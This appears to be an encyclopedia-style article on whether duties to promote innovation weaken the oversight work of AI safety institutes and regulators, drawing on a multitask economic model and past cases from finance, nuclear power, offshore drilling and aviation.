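# Innovation mandates in AI regulators and government AI safety institutes

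## What an innovation mandate is and which AI bodies have one

Since 2023, governments in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have set up public bodies to test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or to enforce rules on it, and older regulators have taken on similar work. Most of these bodies also have an innovation mandate, meaning that a law, a mission statement or a minister's instruction requires them to support innovation, economic growth or competitiveness. Such a mandate raises the question of whether a body that has to help an industry can also police it, which regulators of banks and aircraft faced long before anyone regulated AI.

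A body has a dual mandate when it is responsible for both protection (guarding the public against harm from an industry) and promotion (helping that industry grow). The recitals of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) describe the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, as one of several measures towards a "twin objective" of promoting the uptake of AI and addressing its risks. The AI Office, which applies the Act's rules on general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots, usable for many tasks), received both protection and promotion tasks.

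Regulatory capture differs from a dual mandate. It occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, without anyone having to order it. It can result from daily contact with the industry, a shortage of independent experts or the prospect of an industry job, even if the regulator's only formal task is protection. A dual mandate is assigned publicly from above, and officials can carry it out without favouring anyone. The worry behind much of the debate is that a dual mandate makes capture easier, because an official who is lenient with a company can describe this as doing the job.

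### Regulators and testing institutes

A regulator has legal powers to demand documents, order a company to change or withdraw a product, and fine a company that breaks the rules. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom, all have powers like these. A testing institute is closer to a laboratory inside government and cannot give orders to anyone. Its staff run experiments on AI models, for instance to find out how much a model would help someone mount a cyberattack, and report the results to ministers, the developer and sometimes the public.

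The UK AI Security Institute (the UK institute) is of this second type. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on the goodwill of the leading developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Its American counterpart (the US centre) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. After an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*, 2026), the centre took the name now on its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, in autumn 2026.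 Like the UK institute, it works through voluntary agreements under which companies let it test their models.

British ministers have so far chosen not to give the UK institute statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Her successor as AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, seemed more open in 2026, when he said the government would look at compulsory testing before release if it seemed useful (ITPro, *Reports*). That November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory tests on the grounds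 that Britain might lose access to overseas technology if it legislated alone (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). His argument is about promoting AI, but it directly affects how much protection the institute can offer.

A regulator that has to consider growth might open fewer investigations, settle cases earlier or write gentler guidance, and outsiders can search its record for signs of this. A testing institute cannot impose fines, and a company that dislikes its findings can stop sending it models. Its staff therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, whether or not they have been told to promote it. If an institute with an innovation mandate tests timidly, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the mandate or its dependence on companies. This dependence might even be a reason for a dual mandate, if companies share more with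 a body they find helpful.

Under Article 3 of its founding decision, the AI Office does both an institute's work, developing tools and benchmarks for evaluating models, and a regulator's, investigating possible infringements. Formally, it helps prepare decisions that the Commission takes.

### Five forms of innovation mandate

Innovation mandates vary in how firmly they bind. The weaker ones consist of a name or a mission statement. The US centre's title gained the word "Innovation" in 2025, when Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick announced what the headline in the US Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* calls a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" centre. NIST now describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government, and its listed tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".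 Because a mission statement is not a law, a citizen could hardly sue over a breach of it, but staff and companies can infer from it what the leadership wants.

A ministerial steer is more specific. Inside a government department it can be an order. Kyle (2025), then the UK technology secretary, wrote to a Commons committee chair that he had "instructed the Institute" to take a leading role in testing models from any source. That order concerned protection, but a minister could give one about growth in the same way. Independent regulators get a softer strategic steer, a published statement of the priorities the government would like them to follow. In an answer of July 2025, Clark mentioned giving regulators "clear strategic direction" and, in the next sentence, fast and wide adoption of AI. A regulator may lawfully depart from a steer, but its leaders will remember that ministers have a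 hand in appointing them.

A have-regard duty puts the instruction into law. The regulator must consider innovation or growth when it makes a decision, but it may decide that something else matters more. A British court can strike down a decision if the regulator ignored a factor that the law required it to consider, but how much weight the factor deserved is mostly for the regulator to decide. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 requires the ICO to have regard to the desirability of promoting innovation and competition.

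The same Act also gave the ICO more powers. Since February 2026, the regulator has been able to require an organisation to commission a report from a third party, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions on new investigatory powers for Information Commissioner*. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, notes wider fining powers and advises watching for guidance that follows the government's growth priorities. A new innovation mandate can therefore come with new means of protection, so its wording alone is poor evidence of weaker oversight.

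A statutory objective requires a body to pursue a goal rather than only consider it. In the usual British example, a 2023 law gave the Financial Conduct Authority a secondary objective of advancing growth and international competitiveness. Among the AI bodies, the AI Office comes closest to having such an objective. Under Article 2 of its founding decision, it "shall support" the faster development and use of trustworthy AI that contributes to "the competitiveness and the economic growth of the Union". This objective is statutory only in a loose sense, because the Commission adopted the decision itself and could revise it without a vote in the European Parliament.

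The strongest form is an operating duty, a requirement to run a service for firms. Under the AI Act, each EU member state must ensure that its competent authorities, the national bodies that apply the Act, set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a time-limited scheme in which a firm develops or tests a product under supervision. The AI Office must contribute technical support, advice and tools for these schemes. An operating duty takes up staff time every week, and it can involve officials working directly with firms that their authority may later have to investigate.

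This ranking is by legal force, which can differ from practical influence. A minister who controls an institute's budget may influence it more in one conversation than a parliament does through a have-regard duty. A single regulator can also be subject to several forms at once, such as a steer and a duty.

### The bodies and their mandates

The UK's AI Security Institute is hard to classify because its own mission, to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", does not include promoting innovation. The growth language comes from ministers and its parent department. Ministers changed its name from Safety to Security in February 2025 under the heading *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle presented the change as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". Its parent department at the time, the Department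 for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), had a remit to drive economic growth, according to BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector*.

In July 2026 a new prime minister's reorganisation split up DSIT's functions and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute sits alongside the lead on AI adoption in the civil service and near a new AI Taskforce whose job includes unlocking growth. Being close to these teams is a weaker form of innovation mandate than even a mission statement, but it could still matter if the people who want AI adopted quickly are also the first to read the institute's warnings.

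The table shows the main form of mandate for each body. For the three UK regulators, the last column gives the sponsoring department, which does not direct their casework.

| Body | Founded | Powers | Main form of innovation mandate | Parent or sponsoring department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | November 2023 | None over companies; tests by consent | Ministerial statements; nothing in its own mission | Cabinet Office (DSIT until July 2026) |
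| US centre | 2023 | None over companies; voluntary agreements | Name and mission statement | NIST, Department of Commerce |
| AI Office | January 2024 | Investigates providers of general-purpose models; the Commission can fine them | Written task to support growth, close to a statutory objective; help with sandboxes | European Commission, Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology |
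| EU competent authorities | Varies; many existed before the AI Act | Supervise AI systems on national markets; corrective orders and fines | Operating duty (sandboxes) | Varies by member state |
| CMA | 2013 | Can block mergers, impose remedies and fine | Strategic steer | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| ICO | 1984, as the Data Protection Registrar | Can investigate, issue orders and fine | Have-regard duty | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) |
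| Ofcom | 2002 | Can investigate, issue orders and fine, including under the Online Safety Act | Have-regard duties | DCMS |

The ICO passed its functions to a new body, the Information Commission, on 30 September 2026, though "ICO" is still the more familiar name. A board now makes the decisions that a single commissioner used to make. DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) describes the role and powers as unchanged.

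### What would count as weaker oversight

Six measures help to judge whether an innovation mandate has weakened a body's oversight: the scope of its testing, its access to models before release, the publication of its findings, its enforcement action, its staff and money, and its freedom from political direction. Each can change for reasons unrelated to innovation, as when a government short of money cuts a body's budget. The most useful evidence is a change that follows a new mandate and does not occur in a comparable body without one, but such comparisons will be rough because there are so few bodies and their records are so short.

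A body's scope is the list of risks and models it examines. A body that shortens this list may be retreating from oversight or concentrating on fewer subjects. In his letter of February 2025, Kyle ruled out a focus on bias and freedom of speech at the UK institute and pointed to other programmes in his department that dealt with those matters. How much oversight the public lost depends on what those programmes went on to do.

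Access before release matters because testers who first see a model on launch day can describe a danger but can do little to prevent it. Narayan called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States shared it. Testers also need enough time with the model, and a developer may or may not switch off its safeguards for them. Publishing findings is the closest thing a testing institute has to a sanction, so it matters whether the institute publishes findings that embarrass a company or a government as readily as flattering ones.

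Only regulators can take enforcement action, which covers investigations, orders and fines. A regulator with few cases may be timid, or the firms it oversees may be obeying the law. The AI Security Institute reports resources of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million in research grants. Such totals can mislead when a body has a dual mandate, because its promotional work may absorb any increase.

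Political direction is the hardest of the six to observe from outside. The visible signs are ministers choosing what a body tests, holding back a finding or removing a chair. Some direction is part of the arrangement for an institute inside a department, as Kyle's word "instructed" shows. Independent regulators are supposed to have more distance from ministers. In a March 2026 House of Lords debate on the ICO's reform, one peer promised to watch whether the new commission remained "a defender of the public, not an instrument of the department" (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026).

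## The case that promoting an industry weakens its oversight

A dual mandate could weaken a regulator even if no minister ever interfered in a case, because officials can more easily get credit for promoting an industry than for preventing harm. Helping an industry grow produces countable results within a year or two, such as new firms, faster approvals or an investment that a minister can announce. Prevented harm is harder to demonstrate. An official who stops a bank from making dangerous loans in a good year cannot prove that the bank would otherwise have failed, and the bank will complain about the lost business. If budgets and careers depend on visible results, staff time will drift towards promotion even if nobody decides to neglect protection.

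Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the economics behind this worry in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. They studied cases where one party (the principal) delegates several tasks to another (the agent) and can measure some of the tasks better than others. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity hardly at all, so a teacher who earns more for higher scores has a reason to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity.

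Another example is a builder who renovates a house. The owner can check whether the work finished on time but cannot easily measure the builder's attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if the job is worthless to the owner unless the builder takes some care, the owner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, even though punctuality is valuable. The proof assumes that people willingly do a certain amount of work and will divide it between tasks as the client asks. A bonus for one task ends their willingness to divide it that way. Civil servants on fixed salaries are in much the same position, which is a reason to be careful about rewarding only one of their tasks.

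The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes with it for attention. A government that cannot measure how well a regulator protects the public should therefore hesitate to reward it for promoting the industry, even if growth is a priority.

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, adapted the theory to US federal agencies, which legislatures do not pay by commission. Congress can instead raise or cut an agency's budget, widen or narrow its jurisdiction, or call its head to a hostile hearing. These tools are less precise than pay and take up politicians' time, but they still reward some work more than other work. Biber concluded that agencies will do too much on goals that are easy to measure and too little on conflicting goals that are hard to measure. This can happen without regulatory capture, even if officials want exactly what Congress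 wants.

Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which had to produce timber while also looking after wildlife and recreation. It kept favouring timber for years after laws passed in 1960 and 1976 called for a broader approach. Biber attributed much of the delay to the Service's slowness in gathering information about anything except timber, and to the professional outlook of its staff. He did not think anyone had acted in bad faith.

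He also raised the possibility that the Forest Service was doing what members of Congress actually wanted, since they kept asking it for higher timber sales. The same could be true of any regulator whose ministers call for growth in their speeches. If it then goes easier on firms, the innovation mandate may be working as ministers intended, and the complaint should be that nobody told the public, who bear the risk, that oversight was being weakened in exchange for growth.

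### A model with two kinds of effort

The argument fits into a model much simpler than Holmstrom and Milgrom's own. An agency chooses how much effort to put into protection, t₁, and into promotion, t₂. The rewards for a unit of each, in money, praise or career prospects, are b₁ and b₂. The agency maximises

b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ − ½t₁² − ½t₂² − γt₁t₂

The first two terms are the rewards. The squared terms are the cost of effort, which grows faster than effort because each extra hour is harder to find than the last. The last term is how the two tasks affect each other, with γ (gamma) between −1 and 1. If γ is positive, work on one task makes the other harder, as when the same few experts have to do both. If γ is negative, work on one makes the other easier, as when officials who advise a firm learn things that later help them inspect it.

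At the agency's best choice, a little more effort on either task earns exactly what it costs. For protection this gives b₁ = t₁ + γt₂, and for promotion b₂ = t₂ + γt₁. Solving the two equations together gives, as long as both efforts are positive,

t₁ = (b₁ − γb₂) / (1 − γ²)

The table sets the reward for protection at 0.4 throughout and changes only the reward for promotion.

| γ | Reward for promotion (b₂) | Protection effort (t₁) | Promotion effort (t₂) |
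|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 1.07 |

When γ is 0.5, a new reward for promotion cuts protection by two-thirds, from 0.40 to 0.13, even though the agency gets as much credit for protection as before. (In the top row, the equations would make promotion negative, so t₂ stays at its floor of zero and t₁ equals b₁.) When γ is −0.5, the same reward raises protection from 0.53 to 0.93.

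When γ is 0.5, the agency ignores a promotion reward below 0.2, and protection stays at 0.40. If the reward reaches 0.8, protection falls to zero. This may partly explain why a statutory have-regard duty can do no harm for years and then start to matter once a minister takes an interest.

A government could restore protection by raising the reward for it. In the second row of the table, b₁ would have to rise from 0.4 to 0.6 to bring protection back to 0.40. But raising b₁ requires a way to recognise good protection, and nobody has one. The remaining options are to lower the reward for promotion or to give the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's results on job design favour grouping the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. In their main version of the model, the agent's cost depends only on total effort, which corresponds to γ = 1. All the effort then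 goes to whichever task has the higher reward, so protection falls to zero as soon as b₂ exceeds b₁.

Their advice reverses when two tasks complement each other. The more strongly they do, the more the principal should reward the one that is easy to measure, because the other gains as well. The case against dual mandates therefore depends on γ being positive, meaning that the tasks compete, and no theorem settles whether it is. The sign of γ probably varies within a single agency. Clear guidance can help firms grow and obey the law, whereas an order to delay a product puts the two tasks in direct conflict. Admirers of the sandboxes that financial regulators have run for new firms believe γ is negative for much of a regulator's daily work.

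The size of b₁ is also open to dispute. Regulators have a strong reason to be careful, because they are blamed heavily for disasters and get little credit when nothing goes wrong. The Global City's *Regulating for growth*, which argues the case for London's financial industry, attributes "excessive risk aversion" to politicians and regulators trying to avoid criticism. If that is right, an innovation mandate corrects an existing bias. A peer and former financial analyst made a similar point in March 2026, in Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report) Debate* (2026). The peer said that regulators who expect questions after a failure want to be able to show that they ran all the formal checks on firms, even if those checks rarely prevent wrongdoing. The peer would rather they focused on firms with warning signs such as late accounts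 or constant changes of accountant.

The peer was complaining about heavy regulation, but the multitask theory predicts exactly this behaviour. Officials who fear blame have reason to favour protection they can document afterwards, which may not be the protection that works. An agency could easily end up demanding too much paperwork while hesitating to tell a powerful firm to stop. Blame also comes late. Risks tend to build up during long calm periods, when officials have no failure to answer for and keep receiving requests to help industry.

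### The Financial Services Authority

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks, insurers and brokers until 2013, is the closest precedent for a regulator with a duty to have regard to innovation. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* set it four objectives, none of which was growth: market confidence, public awareness, consumer protection and the reduction of financial crime. The Act also required the FSA to "have regard" to other matters, including the desirability of facilitating innovation and of maintaining the UK's competitive position.

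The mortgage bank Northern Rock needed rescuing in 2007, as did the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in October 2008. The government put £45.5 billion into RBS to keep it from collapsing. The FSA then published explanations of what had gone wrong, which differ in emphasis.

*The Turner Review*, the March 2009 report by Adair Turner, chairman of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), put most of the blame on the FSA's beliefs before the crisis that markets generally correct themselves and that a bank's own managers could judge its risks better than any official. No British authority was properly analysing risks across the whole financial system, and Turner thought this mattered far more than any lapse in supervising a particular firm. He called "light touch" somewhat of a caricature of the FSA's past approach, and his account of that approach does not mention the duty to consider competitiveness.

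The Financial Services Authority's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) gives politics a much larger role. In May 2005 Gordon Brown, then chancellor, promised a new model of regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". Two days later the prime minister, Tony Blair, said in a speech that he was concerned that heavy-handed supervision by the FSA was impeding innovation and business expansion. The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to reassure him. As an example of proportionate regulation, he pointed out that only six people supervised HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. The RBS team was about the same size, and by 2011 the FSA considered such staffing severely deficient.

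McCarthy's letter is probably the best single piece of evidence for the view that promotion weakens oversight. A regulator could show a prime minister a low number of supervisors and get credit for it, while neither could see the risk of having so few. The FSA also judged that if its leaders had proposed tougher capital rules or limits on banks' growth before the summer of 2007, they would almost certainly have met complaints about harm to London's competitiveness.

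The board's agendas fit the theory less neatly. Between January 2006 and July 2007, one of the 61 major topics the board discussed concerned the financial soundness of banks, as did one of 110 items in the chief executive's reports and five of 229 from the director responsible for large retail banks. The board was mostly busy with how firms treated their customers, after a series of scandals over pensions, mortgages and other products. As Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect, a task with visible victims had crowded out one without any, but both tasks involved protection rather than promotion.

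No public record shows month by month how officials spent their time, which would help to separate the two effects. The UK Government's *A new approach to financial regulation*, a Treasury consultation of 2010, contains the clearest official verdict against the competitiveness duty. Ministers saw "a strong argument" that excessive concern for competitiveness was one reason for the regulatory failure. They added that the habit of supporting financial innovation regardless of the consequences had made it easier to overlook what complex new products might do. In 2019 Andrew Bailey, who then ran one of the FSA's successors and later became governor of the Bank of England, said that the FSA had been required to consider competitiveness and "it didn't end well, for anyone", as quoted in the Transparency Task Force's *TTF Response to HM Treasury Proposals on the Future Regulatory Framework* (2022).

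These witnesses had interests of their own. The ministers of 2010 had just replaced the government that had praised light regulation. The FSA looked better if the fault lay with politicians and a worldwide consensus rather than with its own managers. Euromoney's *FSA exonerates RBS executives and itself* mocked this, describing staff who had competently carried out "a lousy regulatory system". The letter to Blair and the staffing figures are harder to dismiss because they date from before the crisis.

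Bad capital rules also explain a good deal. Central banks and regulators across the world had agreed on them and thought them sophisticated. By the stricter definition adopted after the crisis, RBS's core capital at the end of 2007 was about 2 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The new standards require a bank like RBS to hold at least 9.5 per cent in normal times or face limits on its dividends. Other countries whose regulators had no duty like the FSA's also had to rescue banks. The FSA's history best supports a narrower claim, that repeated public pressure from ministers made a weak approach harder to change. The pressure came through speeches and letters, and the wording of the Act probably added little to it.

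### The Office of Thrift Supervision

In the United States, critics of the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) worried mainly about how it was funded. The OTS was part of the Treasury and oversaw thrifts, savings banks that mostly lend for homes. Fees from the thrifts funded the agency. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, paid at least $30 million a year between 2003 and 2008, a Senate subcommittee reported in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* in 2011. That was 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's revenue, even though the OTS still oversaw about 765 thrifts in 2009. American banks could also change regulator by changing their charter, and the old regulator then lost their fees.

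The agency's director, John Reich, wrote in a May 2007 email that Washington Mutual's chief executive was "my largest constituent, asset-wise". Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, treated the email as proof that the OTS could not look at the bank objectively, according to American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs*. The email alone is weak evidence about a whole agency, but the OTS's supervisory record also suggests a lack of objectivity.

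The inspectors general of the Treasury and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays depositors when a bank fails, examined the OTS's record in *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). They found that OTS examiners had repeatedly raised the same problems with the bank's risky lending and weak controls, yet the OTS gave the bank satisfactory overall ratings until 2008. It relied largely on the bank's own system to track whether hundreds of findings were corrected, and it never used its formal enforcement powers. It took informal action in March 2008 and again in September, but by then it was too late, and the bank closed on 25 September.

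The FDIC had asked for more access to the bank's files and met resistance. Under an agreement between the agencies, it had to show that the bank was a high risk before it could get the information it needed to assess that risk. In 2008 the FDIC also pressed the OTS to lower the bank's rating, which the OTS resisted until seven days before the bank failed.

The OTS devoted significant resources to examining Washington Mutual but responded weakly to the results. Its examinations alone would have made it look like a hard-working regulator, and judging an AI body by the number of tests it runs could be misleading in the same way.

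The inspectors attributed the bank's failure primarily to its own high-risk lending strategy, together with the collapse of the housing market. Banks under other regulators failed too. The Treasury OIG (2010), the Treasury's internal watchdog, counted 65 failures by 1 April 2010 among institutions under the OTS and another Treasury regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). Of its first 17 reviews of costly failures, eight concerned the OTS and nine the OCC. These numbers don't give a failure rate for either agency, but they make it hard to treat the OTS as a unique case. A 2010 law abolished the OTS and gave much of its work to the OCC, which also relied on fees, so the reform did not end the dependence on fees.

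The FDIC did little better with its own powers, which shows that a body with one clear goal can still fail to act. Its only interest was protecting the insurance fund, and it had authority to act when the main regulator did not, but it held back in 2008 because of the procedural steps involved.

The OTS case is therefore better evidence about dependence on an industry than about innovation mandates. The agency's core job was safety and soundness, and it did not need a growth duty to be lenient with a large bank. AI testing institutes also depend on companies, but for access to models rather than revenue.

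### Nuclear power, offshore drilling and aviation

Outside finance, the US government has several times removed, or tried to remove, a safety regulator's duty to promote its industry, each time after a scandal or disaster. These cases show what investigators blamed and what happened after any change, but determining whether agencies with a dual mandate fail more often than others would take a statistical comparison across many agencies.

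The Atomic Energy Commission is the classic example. From 1954 it had to encourage a private nuclear power industry and also license that industry's reactors. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's own reactor researchers questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed, and critics accused the commission of dismissing such doubts to keep the industry growing. Congress split the commission in two in 1974. As Biber recounts, safety went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development went to what became the Department of Energy.

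The split had other causes besides the conflict of duties. The 1973 oil crisis had made politicians want a dedicated agency for energy research, and they would probably have reorganised the commission in some form anyway. Any regulator would also have faced some of the commission's difficulties with safety, because reactors were quickly getting larger and most of the people who understood them worked for the government or the manufacturers.

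Five years after the split, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, criticised the operators' training and the design of the control room. It also found that some of the old promotional outlook remained in the new regulator. Many of the regulator's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had approved the reactor's construction in 1969. One can read this as proof that promotion does lasting damage to an agency's culture, and it is also evidence that removing the duty to promote from the law does not fix the agency quickly.

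Revenue was a tempting measure of success for the Minerals Management Service, which regulated the safety of offshore oil rigs but also leased seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Within weeks the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

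In January 2011, the national commission on the spill traced the explosion to a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors. It also faulted the government. In its view, the agency had put revenue ahead of safety for years, and its inspectors lacked the money and technical knowledge to keep up with drilling in very deep water. The case fits the multitask theory unusually well because revenue is much easier to measure than blowouts prevented.

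But presidents and members of Congress from both parties had wanted the revenue and pressed for more drilling, and industry had resisted stricter safety rules with some success. An agency responsible only for safety, with the same budget and the same politicians overseeing it, might have been just as weak. In 2008 the Interior Department's inspector general also found that staff in the royalty programme had accepted gifts from oil companies, misconduct that is closer to capture than to a problem of mandate. The agency is one of three cases in policy scholar Christopher Carrigan's book *Structured to Fail*. The Cato Institute's review of the book lists the others as the Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear regulator, which had to both promote and oversee the country's nuclear power industry. Japan replaced that regulator after the Fukushima accident of 2011.

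The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is closer to a test, because its mandate changed without the agency being broken up. In May 1996 a plane operated by the low-cost airline ValuJet caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Critics said the FAA had been too eager to see new airlines succeed. Accident investigators blamed a maintenance contractor that had packed oxygen generators badly, ValuJet's poor oversight of that contractor, and the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. Months after the crash, Congress made safety the agency's highest priority and cut back its mandate's language about promoting aviation.

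Some of the FAA's promotion duty survived this change, though people often describe it as the end of that duty. Biber quotes the statute as it stood in 2000, four years later, when it still directed the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". In 2009, he still counted the FAA among the agencies with two conflicting goals.

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The majority staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had made bad assumptions about how pilots would react and had withheld information from the FAA. Boeing was in a hurry to match a rival model from Airbus. The staff also blamed the FAA, which had left much of the certification work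 to Boeing's employees. FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour.

People who believe that promotion weakens oversight can answer that the FAA never fully lost its duty to promote aviation, or that the old attitude outlasted the duty. Kemeny's commission said much the same about nuclear power. This answer may be correct for both industries, but if people blame promotion for failures before a reform and its after-effects for failures afterwards, hardly any accident could count against their theory. Delegation is a more specific explanation for the 737 MAX failures. Congress had encouraged the FAA to let manufacturers check their own work, partly because the agency could not afford enough engineers, and a pure safety agency with the same shortage might have done the same.

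The longer record after 1996 does not settle the matter either. Fatal accidents at US airlines became much rarer over the following decade, as one would hope after a reform that put safety first. But the FAA credits much of the improvement to its joint programmes with airlines and manufacturers, which share data about their own mistakes. If the FAA is right, it got better at protection partly by working more closely with the industry, as one would expect if γ is negative.

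## The case that an innovation role strengthens oversight

Supporters of an innovation role worry more that regulators will not understand an industry than that they will like it. An official who helps a company bring a product to market sees how it works and where it fails. Companies are also quicker to mention a problem to a regulator they find useful, and supporters expect other industries to be as open about their mistakes as airlines were with the FAA. In the earlier model, each task makes the other easier, so γ is negative.

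The view that an innovation role strengthens oversight combines five claims, about information, access, talent, political survival and compliance, and some could be true even if others are false. The best evidence comes from the first regulatory sandbox, which the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened for financial technology (fintech) firms in 2016. More than 50 countries have since introduced their own sandboxes.

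### How promotion could help protection

Companies know things about a new product that a regulator does not, such as what went wrong in trials. A regulator that waits for a finished application learns little of this. If its staff follow the product through testing, they can see which of the expected risks are real and change the rules or guidance before most customers have bought the product. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) makes this argument for AI and adds that what regulators learn may matter as much as the outcome of any single trial.

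If the claim about information is right, regulators with such schemes should notice new kinds of harm earlier than similar regulators without them. They should also rewrite rules in response to test results, and some of the new rules should be stricter. If every change loosened a rule, the regulator would probably be learning only what companies wanted it to know.

Access matters most to bodies that depend on voluntary testing agreements, such as the UK institute and the US centre. A company that hands over an unreleased product risks leaks, delays and bad publicity, and it will take those risks more readily if it gets free expert testing or useful advice in return. One would expect companies to give earlier and fuller access to bodies they find helpful, and to keep giving it after those bodies publish embarrassing findings. The public gains little if a body keeps its access by avoiding such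 findings.

Engineers who can examine an advanced product can usually earn more by building one. A regulator cannot match the pay, but an innovation role lets it offer them the chance to see new technology early and help good products succeed, which may appeal more than checking forms. The same engineers can also work on inspections. If this happens, the regulator should fill technical posts faster and keep its staff longer, and some of those engineers should be working on safety tests and enforcement cases.

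The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) reported that the FCA had nearly 100 staff dedicated to fintech, some of whom did policy or support work outside the sandbox. An innovation programme can attract resources, but the headcount does not show how much of those resources went into supervision. Most developing countries that set up a sandbox staffed it from inside the regulator, sometimes with people who lacked the technical skills, so a sandbox does not automatically bring in new experts.

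An innovation role may help an agency survive politically, because a purely protective agency is an easy target for a government that has promised growth. An agency that can point to new firms and investment has supporters in other ministries and in the industry. The US centre survived the change of president in 2025 and gained "Innovation" in its name, as the argument would predict. But this strengthens oversight only if the agency's protective work survives along with its budget. Promotional work can also put an agency at risk later, as it eventually became a reason to break up the Atomic Energy Commission and the Minerals Management Service.

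Finally, firms may follow rules better if the regulator explains them early. A start-up can break a rule only because it could not afford a lawyer, and faults cost less to fix while the product is still being designed. After launch, the regulator has to overcome resistance from a firm whose income depends on the product staying as it is.

The FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019) describes Laka, a bicycle insurer whose customers paid at the end of each month based on that month's claims. While planning its test with the FCA, Laka capped its premiums so customers knew the most they could owe. If early advice works in general, firms that received it should later have fewer breaches and complaints than similar firms that did not.

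### What the fintech sandbox did for firms

A firm applying to the FCA's sandbox must show that its innovation is real, would benefit consumers and needs the regulator's help. Successful applicants get a case officer and usually test the innovation on a limited number of customers for about six months. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* lists the legal tools, which include restricted authorisation, waivers of particular rules and letters promising no enforcement action. It also describes safeguards designed for each test, such as extra capital or a qualified adviser who checks automated financial advice.

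The FCA set up the scheme under its existing powers to support its competition objective, seven years before Parliament gave it a growth objective. The results therefore come from a scheme that the regulator chose to run. A regulator under pressure from ministers to produce growth might run one differently.

By the end of 2023 the sandbox had accepted 172 of 629 applications, according to the FCA's *10 Year Anniversary*. Such heavy selection makes the sandbox's effects hard to measure. In its 2019 evaluation the FCA reported that 76 per cent of the 24 firms that tested in the first cohort were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57 per cent of the firms it had turned down. The sandbox may have helped the accepted firms survive, or the FCA may have picked firms that would have survived anyway. The FCA acknowledged in the evaluation that it could not establish a causal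 link.

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) partly avoids this problem by comparing firms already in the sandbox with firms that would get in later. The comparison was possible because firms entered in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. Since the FCA eventually chose all of them, this method removes much of the difference between accepted and rejected firms. The sample contained 56 start-ups, with records of the capital they raised in each quarter from the start of 2014 to mid-2019.

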